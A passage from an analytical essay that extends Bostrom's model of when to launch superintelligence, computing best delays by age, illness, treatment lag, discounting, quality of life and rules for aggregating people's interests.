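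By years three to five, the death rate of the survivors had fallen to about 7.5% a year, which changes the best delay. If it stayed there, a newly diagnosed patient facing a 50% catastrophe risk and a five-year treatment lag would have about 26 expected years with an immediate launch and 27 with a launch in two years. The difference is small and rests on few survivors, but it means the best delay need not be zero even with this diagnosis. Most patients would die before treatment arrived whichever launch date was chosen, and the few who lived long enough would face a lower death rate while they waited.

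A treatment lag affects people in ordinary health and the dying in opposite ways. Delaying the launch by a month also delays treatment by a month. People in ordinary health will be older when treatment would reach them, and their risk of dying will be higher, so they should want an earlier launch than if treatment were immediate. The next table uses the example schedule and a 50% starting risk.

| Age now | No lag | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
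|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 years | 21.8 years | 19.5 years | 15 years |
| 50 | 15 years | 12.8 years | 10.7 years | 6.8 years |
| 70 | 6.7 years | 4.8 years | 3 years | None |
| 80 | 3 years | 1.4 years | None | None |

Each year of lag between launch and treatment brings the best launch date forward by about five months. With a ten-year lag, a 50-year-old would want a launch in 10.7 years and would receive treatment at nearly 71, compared with 65 if there were no lag.

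### How long the lag might be

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He thinks clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs have weak effects, and that very effective drugs could get through faster. Even if he is right, a lag of five to ten years is too long for most people with advanced cancer to benefit. Within that range, the patient with one year left goes from accepting an 82% risk to refusing any risk above 5%.

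Bostrom writes that AI systems just short of AGI are unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, because many medical innovations need extensive clinical trials and then more time to reach people worldwide. This is also a reason to expect a long lag before medicine produced by superintelligence reaches patients, though he doesn't apply it there. A superintelligence might design better treatments and need fewer experiments, but someone would still have to manufacture and distribute the treatments. Proving that a treatment adds decades to life would also take decades, unless regulators accepted earlier signs that it worked.

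The lag would also differ between patients. The reader of Bostrom's paper who imagined that only billionaires would get the medicine also listed slow diffusion as a likely obstacle. Someone who could join an early trial might wait two years, while a patient with the same disease in a poor country might wait fifteen. If both had two years left on average, the tolerable risk would be about 82% for the first and 23% for the second.

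A partial treatment that keeps the heart working could help someone with heart failure survive until a cure for ageing arrives. If a successful launch quickly produced such treatments, the patient's death rate would fall during the lag before the cure, and they would again have a strong reason to want an early launch.

### Medical progress without superintelligence

Medicine also improves without superintelligence, though slowly. Taylor and colleagues found that one-year survival after a diagnosis of heart failure rose from 74.2% in 2000 to 80.8% in 2016, with improvement in all age groups. The risk of dying in the first year therefore fell by a little under 2% a year. Among patients with metastatic pancreatic cancer in New South Wales, one-year survival rose from 13% for those diagnosed in 2009 to 18.8% for those diagnosed in 2018, so the same risk fell by less than 1% a year.

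Medical progress that cut death rates by 2% a year at every age would hardly change the best delay. With a 50% starting risk, it would lengthen the best delay from 24 to 27 years for a 30-year-old, from 15 to just under 17 years for a 50-year-old, and by less than three months for an 80-year-old. The effect is larger for younger people because improvements have longer to build up before their best launch date.

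A breakthrough would matter far more. If people became confident that "the rate of age-related decline" would fall by 90% within five years, even without AGI, Bostrom says it might make sense to postpone the launch for 50 years. Waiting that long would then carry about the same risk of dying as 9.5 years at today's death rates (five years at the full rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it). His average person's chance of surviving the 50 years would rise from 29% to 79%.

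With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly safety progress, his own timing formula gives a best delay of about 32 years after such a breakthrough. A delay of around 50 years would be best only if safety research progressed at about 5% a year.

His example also treats two kinds of breakthrough as one. The arithmetic is correct if *death rates* fall by 90%. If *ageing* slows by 90%, people stay close to the death rate they have when the breakthrough comes. If it comes in five years, that is excellent for someone who is 30 now but not for someone who is 80, who would remain about as frail as an 85-year-old. The table compares the two breakthroughs, assuming either arrives in exactly five years.

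| Age now | No breakthrough | Ageing slows by 90% | Death rates fall by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 years | 42 years | 38 years |
| 50 | 15 years | 22 years | 27 years |
| 70 | 6.7 years | 7.6 years | 18 years |
| 80 | 3 years | 3 years | 13.5 years |
| 90 | None | None | None |

Slower ageing would widen the disagreement between young and old about when to launch. A fall in death rates would bring a 70- or 80-year-old's best launch date much closer to a 30-year-old's in relative terms. It would not change the best date for a 90-year-old, who has only about an even chance of living until death rates fall.

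### Why expecting a breakthrough changes the best date

Bostrom points out that a foreseeable breakthrough can affect the best launch date before it happens, because it creates two good times to launch. One is before the breakthrough, while people are still dying at today's rates. The other is well after it, when fewer people die while waiting and the catastrophe risk is much lower. To reach the second date, a person must first survive until the breakthrough.

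If death rates are due to fall by 90% in five years, an 80-year-old has a 74% chance of living that long and does better with the later launch date. The two dates are equally good at about 84, and the earlier one is better for anyone older. If the breakthrough is 20 years away, the dividing age is much lower. A 50-year-old would then do slightly better with a launch after 15 years, as if no breakthrough were coming, while a 30-year-old would still do better to wait 38 years.

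One LessWrong reader criticised Bostrom for not estimating the probability of a breakthrough, and for modelling safety progress in great detail while treating life extension without superintelligence as a side case. For young people, this probability matters less than it seems, because a 30-year-old who thinks a breakthrough might come in 20 years should wait at least that long anyway. They can decide what to do next once they know whether it has happened.

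Old people have to gamble on whether medical progress will come. An 80-year-old who would otherwise want a launch in three years could wait until year five to see whether death rates fall, but will have waited too long if they don't. On the figures above, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a breakthrough is greater than about 20%.

### Bostrom's tables on changing death rates

Bostrom tests the effect of changing death rates in a more detailed model, in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists and later slows down. In the first of his eight scenarios, AGI is available immediately and the only question is how long to pause before launch. Research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. Life after launch is twice as good as life now, and people are somewhat averse to risk. They also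 discount the future, valuing each year of life 3% less than the year before it unless stated otherwise.

The table gives his best pauses for this scenario. The first row is his baseline, and the other three come from his Tables 10, 11 and 12.

| Death rate once AGI is available | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2.5% a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
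| Falls to 0.07% | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years | 26.4 years |
| Falls to 0.07%, with 1.5% discounting | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years | 43 years |
| Doubles to 5% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.6 years |

Several answers are exactly 1.3 or 6.3 years because safety research slows down at those points. In the second row, people already have the death rate that a successful launch would give them, yet at a starting risk of 20% the best pause is no longer than before. Bostrom's explanation is that most of the safety gains come early in the pause and that a 3% discount rate outweighs such a low death rate. He says that launching eventually could still be best even if people stopped dying altogether, provided that life would be much better afterwards, people discounted the future and safety kept improving.

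The third row changes the discount rate as well as the death rate, so its longer pauses are not due to better medicine alone. In the fourth row, the world has become more dangerous, and every pause is shorter or unchanged.

The effects are also smaller when AGI is further away. If AGI takes 20 years to arrive and safety progress is 5% a year until then, the best pause for a 50% starting risk is about 11 months. The same fall in death rates extends this to only 1.3 years, because research has already removed much of the danger by then.

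All of these tables give everyone the same death rate and change it for everyone on the same day, so they cannot show how a 30-year-old, who is likely to benefit from new medicine, differs from a cancer patient, who may not live to see it.

### Longevity medicine and cryonics

Several readers thought that Bostrom had overlooked safer ways to save living people. He agreed in the comments that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would lengthen the best timeline for existing people. He thought it would be easier to get people to use longevity medicine than cryonics, but that expensive treatments would be unlikely to make much difference worldwide and that technical progress had been slow. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, and saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

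Cryonics means preserving a person's body or brain at very low temperature after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Nobody has revived a person preserved this way. Bostrom nevertheless saw "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing methods preserve people well enough, and may have done so for decades. He thought the social obstacles were formidable, because hardly anyone signs up and the process cuts people off from everyone they know.

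In the timing model, cryonics reduces the loss from dying during the wait. If someone has a 20% chance that preservation would work and a successful launch would lead to their revival, their loss from dying before launch is 80% of what it would otherwise be. The best delay for an 80-year-old facing a 50% starting risk would then lengthen from 3 years to about 4. With a 50% chance of revival, it would be 7 years.

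For the terminally ill, cryonics is an alternative to an early launch. One commenter noted the irony that Bostrom's argument becomes a good case for cryonics if the probability of AI catastrophe is replaced with the probability that cryonics fails. If treatment came immediately after launch, a dying patient would do better to accept a 50% risk of catastrophe today unless their chance of revival after a later, nearly safe launch was above 50%. A lag between launch and treatment lowers that threshold, because the patient may die before treatment arrives. Of the New South Wales patients diagnosed with metastatic pancreatic cancer in 2016, 5.8% were alive five years later. With a five-year lag, a patient with that chance of survival should prefer cryonics and a much later launch if their chance of revival is above about 6%.

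## How patience, caution and quality of life change the gap between ages

Most of the delays so far are calculated by valuing every future year of life equally, no matter how distant or how good it is, but few people value their lives that way. Bostrom adds three preferences to his model, the same for everyone: people may care less about the distant future, expect a better life after a successful launch, and value each extra year less than the one before. When death rates rise with age, caring less about the distant future and expecting a better life after launch together roughly halve the gap between the best delays for a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old, although either one alone changes the gap little.

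### Caring less about later years

A discount rate, written ρ, measures how quickly a person's concern for their own future fades. A year of life t years away counts e^(−ρt) times as much as one starting today. At 3%, Bostrom's middle value, a year of life 50 years away counts 22% as much. The rate covers only impatience, because the death rate already accounts for the chance of not living that long.

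Discounting greatly reduces the value of a successful launch. The 1,400 years of life that follow one are worth 1/(m₁ + ρ), or about 33 undiscounted years. Living forever would be worth hardly any more, so it matters much less whether 1,400 years is the right figure. Bostrom told a critic in the comments on his post that, even if success brought a billion years of life, his fuller models would not always favour an immediate launch.

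Discounting future years at 3% changes the choice between launching now and never launching. The average person's own remaining 40 years are then worth about 18, so the highest catastrophe risk they should accept falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also makes age matter much more. On the example schedule of death rates, the threshold is about 22% for a 30-year-old and 75% for an 80-year-old, whereas both were above 95% without discounting. The threshold is lower for the young because a young person who cares mainly about the next few decades already expects to live through most of them.

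When people can choose a launch date, discounting gives Bostrom's average person this tolerable risk:

P ≤ (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

A higher discount rate always lowers the tolerable risk and lengthens the delay, because the rate appears only in the denominator of Bostrom's formula for that risk. (One line of his derivation has the wrong sign in an exponent, but the final formula is correct.) With 10% yearly safety progress and a 50% starting risk, the higher rate lowers the tolerable risk from 18.6% to 15.1% and raises the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. With only 1% yearly progress, it lowers the tolerable risk from 69% to 37%, and the advice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

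In this version of the model, impatient people should wait longer. A year before launch is exactly as good as a year after it, so waiting doesn't postpone anything enjoyable. A failed launch would take away the next few years, which are the ones an impatient person cares about most.

### When life after launch is better

Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would make life better as well as longer. With q₀ and q₁ again standing for the quality of a year of life before and after launch, the discounted value of a successful launch is V = q₁ / (m₁ + ρ). For a person whose current death rate is h, waiting a little longer pays as long as

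r × P × V + q₀ > (h + ρ) × (1 − P) × V

This weighs the same gains and losses as the earlier rule, except that the right side now also includes the loss from enjoying the benefits of a launch later. Solving for P gives the general tolerable risk:

P ≤ [h + ρ − q₀(m₁ + ρ)/q₁] / (h + ρ + r)

If q₀ and q₁ are equal, ρ drops out of the numerator and the formula reduces to the discounting rule, with h in place of m₀.

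Without discounting, a better quality of life after launch makes little difference to the best delay, as the blind 50-year-old's case showed. Doubling that quality shortens the average person's best delay only from 9.4 years to 9.2. With 3% discounting, the same doubling shortens it from 11.3 years to 6.7, because good years count for less the later they come.

A better life after launch justifies launching sooner only up to a limit. As q₁ grows, the tolerable risk approaches (h + ρ)/(h + ρ + r), which is 34% for the average person with 3% discounting and 10% safety progress. Bostrom notes that even an infinitely good life after launch would not justify launching at a higher risk, since a later launch would be more likely to deliver it.

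### When impatience starts to shorten the delay

Bostrom says that discounting brings the launch forward once the improvement in quality is "sufficiently large", but he doesn't give the size. It follows from the general formula. A higher discount rate raises the tolerable risk, and so shortens the delay, when

q₁/q₀ > 1 + (h − m₁)/r

With safety progress of 10% a year, life after launch needs to be only 1.23 times as good as life now for the average person. With 1% progress, it would have to be about 3.4 times as good. When research is slow, waiting for a much safer launch takes decades, and someone who heavily discounts the future is reluctant to risk the years they already have.

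Bostrom's appendix tables fit this rule. With life twice as good, a 50% starting risk and 10% progress, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% and then 5% shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 6.7 and then 5.7. With an 80% starting risk and 1% progress, the same increases lengthen it from 21.9 years to 27.1 and then 31.4. A high discount rate favors an earlier launch only for people who expect life to improve by enough, although Bostrom elsewhere says people with high discount rates should want an earlier launch, other things equal.

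The improvement needed also grows with age, because the death rate h rises. With 10% progress, and with h taken at the launch date that would be best for each person without discounting, the improvement needed is about 4% for someone who is now 30, 12% at 50 and 58% at 80. Discounting therefore makes almost any young person who expects a better life want an earlier launch, but it can make an old person who expects only a modest improvement want a later one.

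### When each extra year is worth less

Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. Bostrom models this caution with a standard curve from economics:

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here x is a person's total future years, adjusted for quality and discounting, and γ sets how quickly extra years lose value. Bostrom's middle value for γ is 0.26, based on health economics studies that put the exponent, 1 − γ, between about 0.65 and 0.85. With γ at 0.26, twice as many years are worth only 1.67 times as much, so a person would accept a gamble that either doubles their years or kills them only if the risk of death were below 40%.

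The best delay is the one that maximises

P × u(x_fail) + (1 − P) × u(x_success)

where x_fail counts only life before the launch and x_success adds the life that follows a successful one. No simple formula gives the answer, so Bostrom calculates it numerically.

The next table compares results from his main tables. Each column adds one preference to those before it.

| Starting risk, yearly safety progress | Every year equal | 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Extra years also worth less |
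|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50%, 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80%, 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 80%, 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Preferences matter most when safety research is slow. When it removes half the remaining risk every year, they hardly move the date.

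Caution lengthens the delay slightly. In the third row, it adds 1.7 years and lowers the risk at launch from 24.7% to 20.6%. Bostrom also tries γ values of 0.15 and 0.35, which give delays of 7.7 and 9 years. A differently shaped curve, in which caution increases with the size of the prize, gives 7.4 years.

About half of the extra 1.7 years comes from how Bostrom applies the curve. He averages a person's future years over the chance that they die during the wait, then applies the curve to the average. The people in his model are therefore cautious about the risk of a failed launch but not about the risk of dying while they wait. Applying the curve to each possible lifetime separately would give a best delay of about 7.6 years instead of 8.4.

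The curve also produces some very short delays. With a 20% starting risk and 1% progress, the best delay in Bostrom's table is 4.2 days. That precision is meaningless because the curve is infinitely steep at zero, which makes the first few days of a person's remaining life count for far more than they plausibly should.

### The effect at different ages

The table below applies these preferences to the example schedule of death rates, with a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly safety progress. The discount rate is 3%, life after launch is twice as good as life before it, and γ is 0.26. The last column uses Bostrom's method of averaging.

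| Age now | Every year equal | Discounting only | Better life only | Discounting and better life | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 years | 25.3 years | 23.7 years | 13.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 50 | 15 years | 16.2 years | 14.8 years | 10.6 years | 11.9 years |
| 70 | 6.7 years | 7.8 years | 6.6 years | 5.5 years | 6.8 years |
| 80 | 3 years | 4 years | 3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
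| 90 | None | 8 months | None | None | 1.2 years |

Discounting alone makes everyone want to wait about a year longer, and a better life alone changes almost nothing. Either way, the preferred dates of the 30-year-old and the 80-year-old remain about 21 years apart. Discounting and a better life together reduce the gap to 11 years, almost entirely by making the 30-year-old's date earlier.

People who expect a better life and are impatient for it lose something by waiting, even if they are in no danger of dying. This loss works like an extra death rate of about 1.5% a year in the numerator of the general formula. A 30-year-old's death rate is only 0.06%, so the addition makes their reason to hurry more than twenty times as strong. It matters much less for an 80-year-old, whose death rate is already 4.8%.

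Caution adds between 1.2 and 1.4 years of delay at every age, so it postpones the launch without narrowing the gap between ages. Part of the extra delay for the 90-year-old arises because the curve is steep near zero. The formula counts only future years. If it also counted the years already lived, an 80-year-old would be much further along the curve, where it is nearly straight, and most of their extra caution would disappear.

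A lower starting risk can remove the disagreement between ages. At 5%, a 30-year-old who counted every year equally would wait 13.5 years, but with discounting and a doubled quality of life, people of every age would launch at once. On these inputs, even a person with no risk of dying from ordinary causes should accept a catastrophe risk of 10.8%. At a starting risk of 20%, some disagreement remains. The best delay is 5.3 years at age 30, 3.5 years at 50 and zero at 70, compared with 19.7, 10.2 and 1.5 years without these preferences.

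If life after launch were ten times as good, the best delay with a 50% starting risk would be 8.4 years at age 30, 7.1 at 50, 3.8 at 70 and 1.5 at 80. The best delay for the 30-year-old would then be about seven years longer than for the 80-year-old.

### If people want a better life but not a longer one

A reader of Bostrom's post on LessWrong asked which version of the model would suit people who give significant life extension no value. The reader thought this described most of society. None of Bostrom's versions does, but a small change to the model can answer the question. Suppose that a successful launch doubles the quality of life and leaves everyone's death rate as it would have been. With 3% discounting, the tolerable risk becomes

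P ≤ (1 − q₀/q₁) / (1 + r × A)

where A is the discounted value of the person's ordinary remaining years. It is about 25 at age 30 and 8 at age 80.

If success doesn't lengthen life, the best delays from a 50% starting risk with 10% progress are 11.5 years at age 30, 9.5 at 50, 6.6 at 70, 5 at 80 and 3.4 at 90. The 80-year-old waits about twice as long as when success brings 1,400 years of life, because dying before the launch no longer means losing centuries. The 30-year-old waits two years less. Their best delays now differ by only 6.5 years, which means that much of the conflict between old and young depends on the promise of a much longer life.

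### If patience varies with age

For convenience, Bostrom uses a single discount rate for everyone. But people may well become more or less patient as they age, so the next table gives the best delays at different rates. It assumes that life after launch is twice as good, with the same starting risk and rate of progress as before.

| Discount rate | Age 30 | Age 50 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 years | 14.8 years | 3 years |
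| 1.5% | 17.3 years | 12.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 3% | 13.5 years | 10.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 5% | 10.4 years | 8.8 years | 2.4 years |

Patience has little effect on the best date for an 80-year-old. Raising the discount rate from zero to 5% moves that date by about seven months, compared with more than 13 years for a 30-year-old. The gap between the best dates for young and old is about 15 years if the young discount at 1.5% and the old at 5%, but under eight years if those rates are swapped.

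Quality of life after launch also affects the best delay more for the young than for the old. With 3% discounting, an 80-year-old's best delay falls from 4 years if life after launch is no better to 1.5 years if it is ten times as good. A 30-year-old's falls from 25.3 years to 8.4, and even a 25% improvement lowers it to 19.6. The gap between their best delays therefore depends mostly on how much better the young expect their lives to become.

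### How much better health would be worth

Doctors and health economists can measure part of this improvement with a *time trade-off*, in which they ask people how much of their remaining life they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. Someone who thinks nine months in excellent health would be as good as a year in their present state has a score of 0.75.

Pallimed's *Changing treatment preferences in CHF* (2009) describes how this worked in a trial of 404 patients who had been hospitalized with heart failure and whose average age was in the upper fifties. A nurse asked them the questions aloud one, two, three and six months into the study, without their family present if possible. The nurse first asked them to choose between two years in their current health and a single day in excellent health. Scores could range from 0, for a patient who cared only about quality of life,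 to 1, for one who cared only about length.

*Health values of the seriously ill* covers 1,438 patients at five American academic medical centres. They had at least one of nine diseases, and about half of patients like them would die within six months. Near the start of the study, their average score was 0.73, where 1 is excellent health, though scores varied widely. That average implies that excellent health would make a year of their lives about 37% better, well short of the doubling that Bostrom assumes. The size of the improvement makes almost no difference to when they should want a launch. With such a high death rate and immediate treatment after launch, their tolerable risk is between 91% and 93% whether life would be 37% better or ten times as good.

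People over 80 could plausibly live to see a launch within a few years. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) interviewed patients and their surrogates, the relatives or others who would make decisions for them. As Bostrom reports, more than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The surrogates underestimated this reluctance. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less time than before.

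Bostrom uses the study to argue that very old people still place a high value on staying alive, against the view that seventy years make a full life. The study supports that claim, but it also counts against his assumption that life after launch would be twice as good, at least in terms of health. Someone who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health thinks it would improve their life by at most 9%.

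With a quality-of-life improvement of only 9% and 3% discounting, an 80-year-old's best delay is 3.8 years instead of 2.6. Better medicine would not improve the quality of life of a 30-year-old already in excellent health, so their best delay would be 25.3 years, and the gap would again exceed 21 years. Discounting brings the best delays for old and young people close together only if a successful launch improves life in ways other than health, such as through wealth or free time. Bostrom expects great abundance, but patients' answers about their health don't measure how much they would value it.

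Adaptation may explain why such sick people rate their lives so highly. In the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, Tsevat suggested that people get used to illnesses and disabilities they might once have thought unbearable. His team had earlier asked people with HIV or AIDS whether they would trade time for better health. Many refused, and their answers stayed the same as the disease progressed. If people adapt to good fortune in the same way, the improvement after a launch might also feel smaller than they expect. That would be another reason to doubt a large value for q₁.

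*States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016) cites earlier studies in which a significant minority, and sometimes a majority, rated states such as severe dementia as worse than death. In the model, such a state has a negative q₀. If an 80-year-old's current life were half as bad as life after launch would be good, their tolerable risk today would be 51%, compared with 34% for someone whose life would double in quality. That 80-year-old should therefore want to launch immediately at a 50% risk. However, the studies included healthy people imagining conditions they had never lived with, and Tsevat's work on adaptation suggests caution about applying their ratings to patients who have.

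### Whether reluctance to lose a month means reluctance to gamble

A patient who cares mainly about staying alive could sensibly refuse to give up a month for better health, yet risk their life on a launch. The time trade-off means losing time for certain in exchange for better health, while a launch offers a chance of much more time.

Tsevat told the Los Angeles Times that patients who refused to trade time were also more likely to want resuscitation and other life-prolonging treatment. That fits with a strong wish to live longer, but it doesn't show whether they would risk the time they have left. A patient whose heart has stopped loses little if resuscitation fails, whereas a failed AI launch could take away months or years someone would otherwise have had.

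Bostrom's curve gives some idea of how cautious a patient would have to be to refuse a launch. Suppose a patient has an average of one year left and must choose between a launch today, with immediate treatment if it succeeds, and no launch at all. With 3% discounting, a doubled quality of life and γ at 0.26, they should accept a catastrophe risk of up to about 95%. They would refuse a 50% risk only if γ were above about 0.84, more than twice the highest value Bostrom considers. A patient that cautious would also refuse a gamble to double their remaining time unless the risk of death were below about 11%.

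## Combining the interests of all living people into one delay

In Bostrom's model, superintelligence launches only once, so everyone shares the same launch date. A 30-year-old might do best with a launch in 24 years, and an 80-year-old with one in three years. Choosing a single date requires a rule for combining their interests, and different reasonable rules give dates years apart.

### Three rules and three dates

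Suppose that everyone now alive is 30, 50 or 70 years old, in equal numbers, with the death rates in the example schedule. The other inputs are illustrative, as before: a 50% starting risk, safety progress of 10% a year and 1,400 years of life after a successful launch. Considered separately, the 30-year-olds would be best served by a delay of 24 years, the 50-year-olds by 15 years and the 70-year-olds by 6.7 years.

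- The *total rule* picks the delay that gives the whole group the most expected years of life. Here that is 11.8 years.
- The *median rule* lines people up by their best delay and follows the person in the middle. That is the 50-year-old, so the delay is 15 years.
- The *earliest-date rule* never lets the wait run past anyone's best delay. The 70-year-old sets the date, at 6.7 years.

The table gives each person's chance of living to see a successful launch. The last column gives the expected number who would do so in a group of 300 people, 100 of each age.

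| Delay | Age 30 | Age 50 | Age 70 | Out of 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 150 |
| 6.7 years (earliest-date rule) | 75% | 73% | 63% | 211 |
| 11.8 years (total rule) | 84% | 80% | 57% | 221 |
| 15 years (median rule) | 88% | 80% | 48% | 217 |
| 24 years (best for the 30-year-old) | 91% | 72% | 19% | 183 |

All three rules do much better than launching now, and they produce similar totals. They differ mainly in who loses out. Moving the launch from 15 years to 11.8 lowers a 30-year-old's chance by 3.5 percentage points and a 50-year-old's by less than one, but raises a 70-year-old's by more than eight. Under the median rule, the 70-year-old is outvoted no matter how much they stand to lose.

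The earliest-date rule lets the person with the least time left set the delay for everyone. It looks like a fair compromise in the example only because nobody there is older than 70. Adding a single 90-year-old would cut the delay to zero and expose everyone to the 50% risk. Among eight billion people, someone is always close enough to death to want an immediate launch, so the rule gives no delay at this starting risk.

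Preferences of the kind Bostrom adds to his model bring the three dates closer together. With 3% discounting and a life twice as good after launch, the total rule gives a delay of 8.8 years, the median rule 10.6 and the earliest-date rule 5.5.

People also care about each other. An old person may want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, while a young person may want an earlier one for the sake of a parent or grandparent. Bostrom guesses that these concerns total up to "roughly a wash", which is plausible for the total, but their effects on the dates people would choose don't cancel out. If a 70-year-old and her 30-year-old grandchild each cared about the other as much as about themselves, both would choose a delay of about 10.5 years. The grandmother would wait four years longer than she would for herself, but the grandchild would wait more than thirteen years less, because a late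 launch harms her far more than a somewhat early one harms the grandchild.

### What the total rule adds up

The total rule has a launch condition much like an individual's. Let N be the number of present people still alive at some moment, and D the number of them dying each year. Waiting a little longer removes catastrophe risk for all N people, but D of them a year die and miss a launch that would have gone well with probability 1 − P. Measured in post-launch lifetimes, waiting pays as long as

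N × r × P + N × m₁ > D × (1 − P)

Dividing by N turns the right-hand side into an average death rate, H = D/N. The total is therefore largest when the catastrophe risk has fallen to

P = (H − m₁) / (H + r)

This is the individual's tolerable risk with H in place of h. The average covers only people alive today who have survived to the time in question, so it changes both as they grow older and as the frailest die. In the three-age group, H is 0.8% today and 1.85% after 11.8 years, when the tolerable and actual risks are both 14.4%. The surviving 70-year-olds, by then nearly 82, account for more than three quarters of the group's deaths at that point.

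Years lived before the launch hardly affect the result, because a successful launch is worth 1,400 years to each survivor. Maximising total life-years is therefore nearly the same as maximising the number of people now alive who live to see a successful launch. A survivor of 82 adds as much to the total as a survivor of 42, since both would then have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. This utilitarian calculation therefore doesn't favour the young, who usually have more years to lose.

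The total rule would favour young people if the gain from superintelligence were smaller. Suppose a successful launch added only 20 years to each survivor's remaining life. On the example schedule, the 42-year-old would then have 59 years ahead and the 82-year-old 29, so the younger survivor would count about twice as much. A failed launch would also take more years from the younger person. The total rule would give a delay of about 17 years instead of 11.8. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would reverse ageing should expect the total rule to give a delay closer to the one young people want.

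### The death rate of everyone now alive

Bostrom assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year for the actual world population. He also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year. *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives a United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people for July 2026. Dividing the yearly deaths by that population gives a death rate of about 0.75%, less than a third of the rate in his model.

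The death rate matters a good deal for the launch date. With safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting, the tolerable risk of catastrophe today is 18.6% at a death rate of 2.5%, but only about 6% at a death rate of 0.75%.

Bostrom's 2.5% comes from his estimate that people have 40 years left on average. With the 2026 figures in StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*, the average would be nearly 43. Both death rates are compatible with an average of 40 years left because they cover different periods. If 8.3 billion people have 40 years left on average, they will live 332 billion years between them and each die once. That is one death for every 40 years lived, or 2.5% a year averaged over their remaining lives. The 0.75% is this year's rate, when most of them are young or middle-aged. The rate must eventually rise well above 2.5% to bring the average up to 2.5%.

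Assuming a constant death rate therefore puts too many of the world's deaths in the next ten or twenty years, just as it overstates a young person's risk of dying in that period. UN Geneva's *Growing or shrinking* (2024) reports a projection that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or above, up from 17% in 1995.

A rough calculation of how fast the rate rises applies the example schedule to an approximate world age structure. Because the schedule was fitted to Americans, who die at lower rates than the world as a whole, the calculation first raises every death rate by 43% so that today's average is 0.75%.

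| Years from now | Death rate of present people still alive | Tolerable risk | Actual risk, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% | 6% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 8.3% | 17.4% |
| 15 | 1.2% | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 11% | 6.1% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 18.2% | 0.7% |

The two risks become equal after about 15 and a half years, when both are just under 10%. Bostrom's formula gives 9.4 years for the same inputs. The gap is larger at a starting risk of 20%, where the risks become equal after just under nine years but his table gives eight months. At a starting risk of 5%, an immediate launch is best under both methods.

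So Bostrom's finding that the best delays are mostly short depends partly on assuming a constant death rate. The correction is smaller when measured in lives. Launching after 9.4 years would let about 75% of the people now alive see a successful launch in expectation, compared with just under 78% at the better date, which is still a difference of more than 200 million people. With a 50% starting risk, discounting at 3% and doubling the quality of life shorten the best delay to about ten years, compared with 6.7 in his version.

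The calculation is crude because it ignores the high death rates of infants and assumes that medicine stays at its present level. The assumption about medicine probably matters little over 15 years, since the United Nations expects global life expectancy at birth to rise only from 73.3 years in 2024 to about 77.4 in 2054. A much larger improvement in medicine would postpone the date, as it does for individuals.

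### People born during the wait

The group of people now alive can only shrink. If the launch came 15 years from now, more than a billion of them would have died by then, and a new generation of children would have been born. Decision-makers at that time who also counted only living people would include those children, and might choose to wait longer.

Rerunning Bostrom's model each year for whoever is then alive would push the launch date back, but not forever. The catastrophe risk falls during the wait, so each run recommends a shorter remaining wait. A LessWrong reader had thought the model could keep recommending another three years each time. If new births kept the average death rate at 0.75%, the tolerable risk would stay near 6% and the launch would come after about 20 years instead of 15.5.

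Bostrom notes in a footnote that if the people with influence over the launch are always neither very old nor very sick, each new cohort may have its own reasons to postpone it. In the example schedule, a fixed group of people who are 50 today would launch in 15 years, at age 65. A committee that replaced its members as they aged, so that they were always 50, would wait 28 years, until the risk fell to 2.6%. A committee whose members were always 30 would never launch, because their death rate is already below the one Bostrom assumes after a successful launch. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement, and he worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion.

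### When a majority can settle the date

The total rule requires a planner who adds up everyone's years and acts on the sum. One critic on LessWrong complained that this reverses the surgery comparison, because a "utilitarian social planner" decides about the operation without regard to the patient's own preferences. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth, and suggested that it might be one caucus in a "moral parliament", in which several moral views share the decision. His reply addresses which values to count but leaves open who gets to decide, and a vote is the obvious alternative to a planner.

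A majority vote gives a stable answer if each person's welfare has a single peak, meaning that it rises with the delay up to their best date and falls after it. The median voter's best date then beats every other date in a head-to-head vote. The median voter and everyone whose best date is earlier would vote against any later date, and together they make up at least half of the electorate. The same argument applies to any earlier date.

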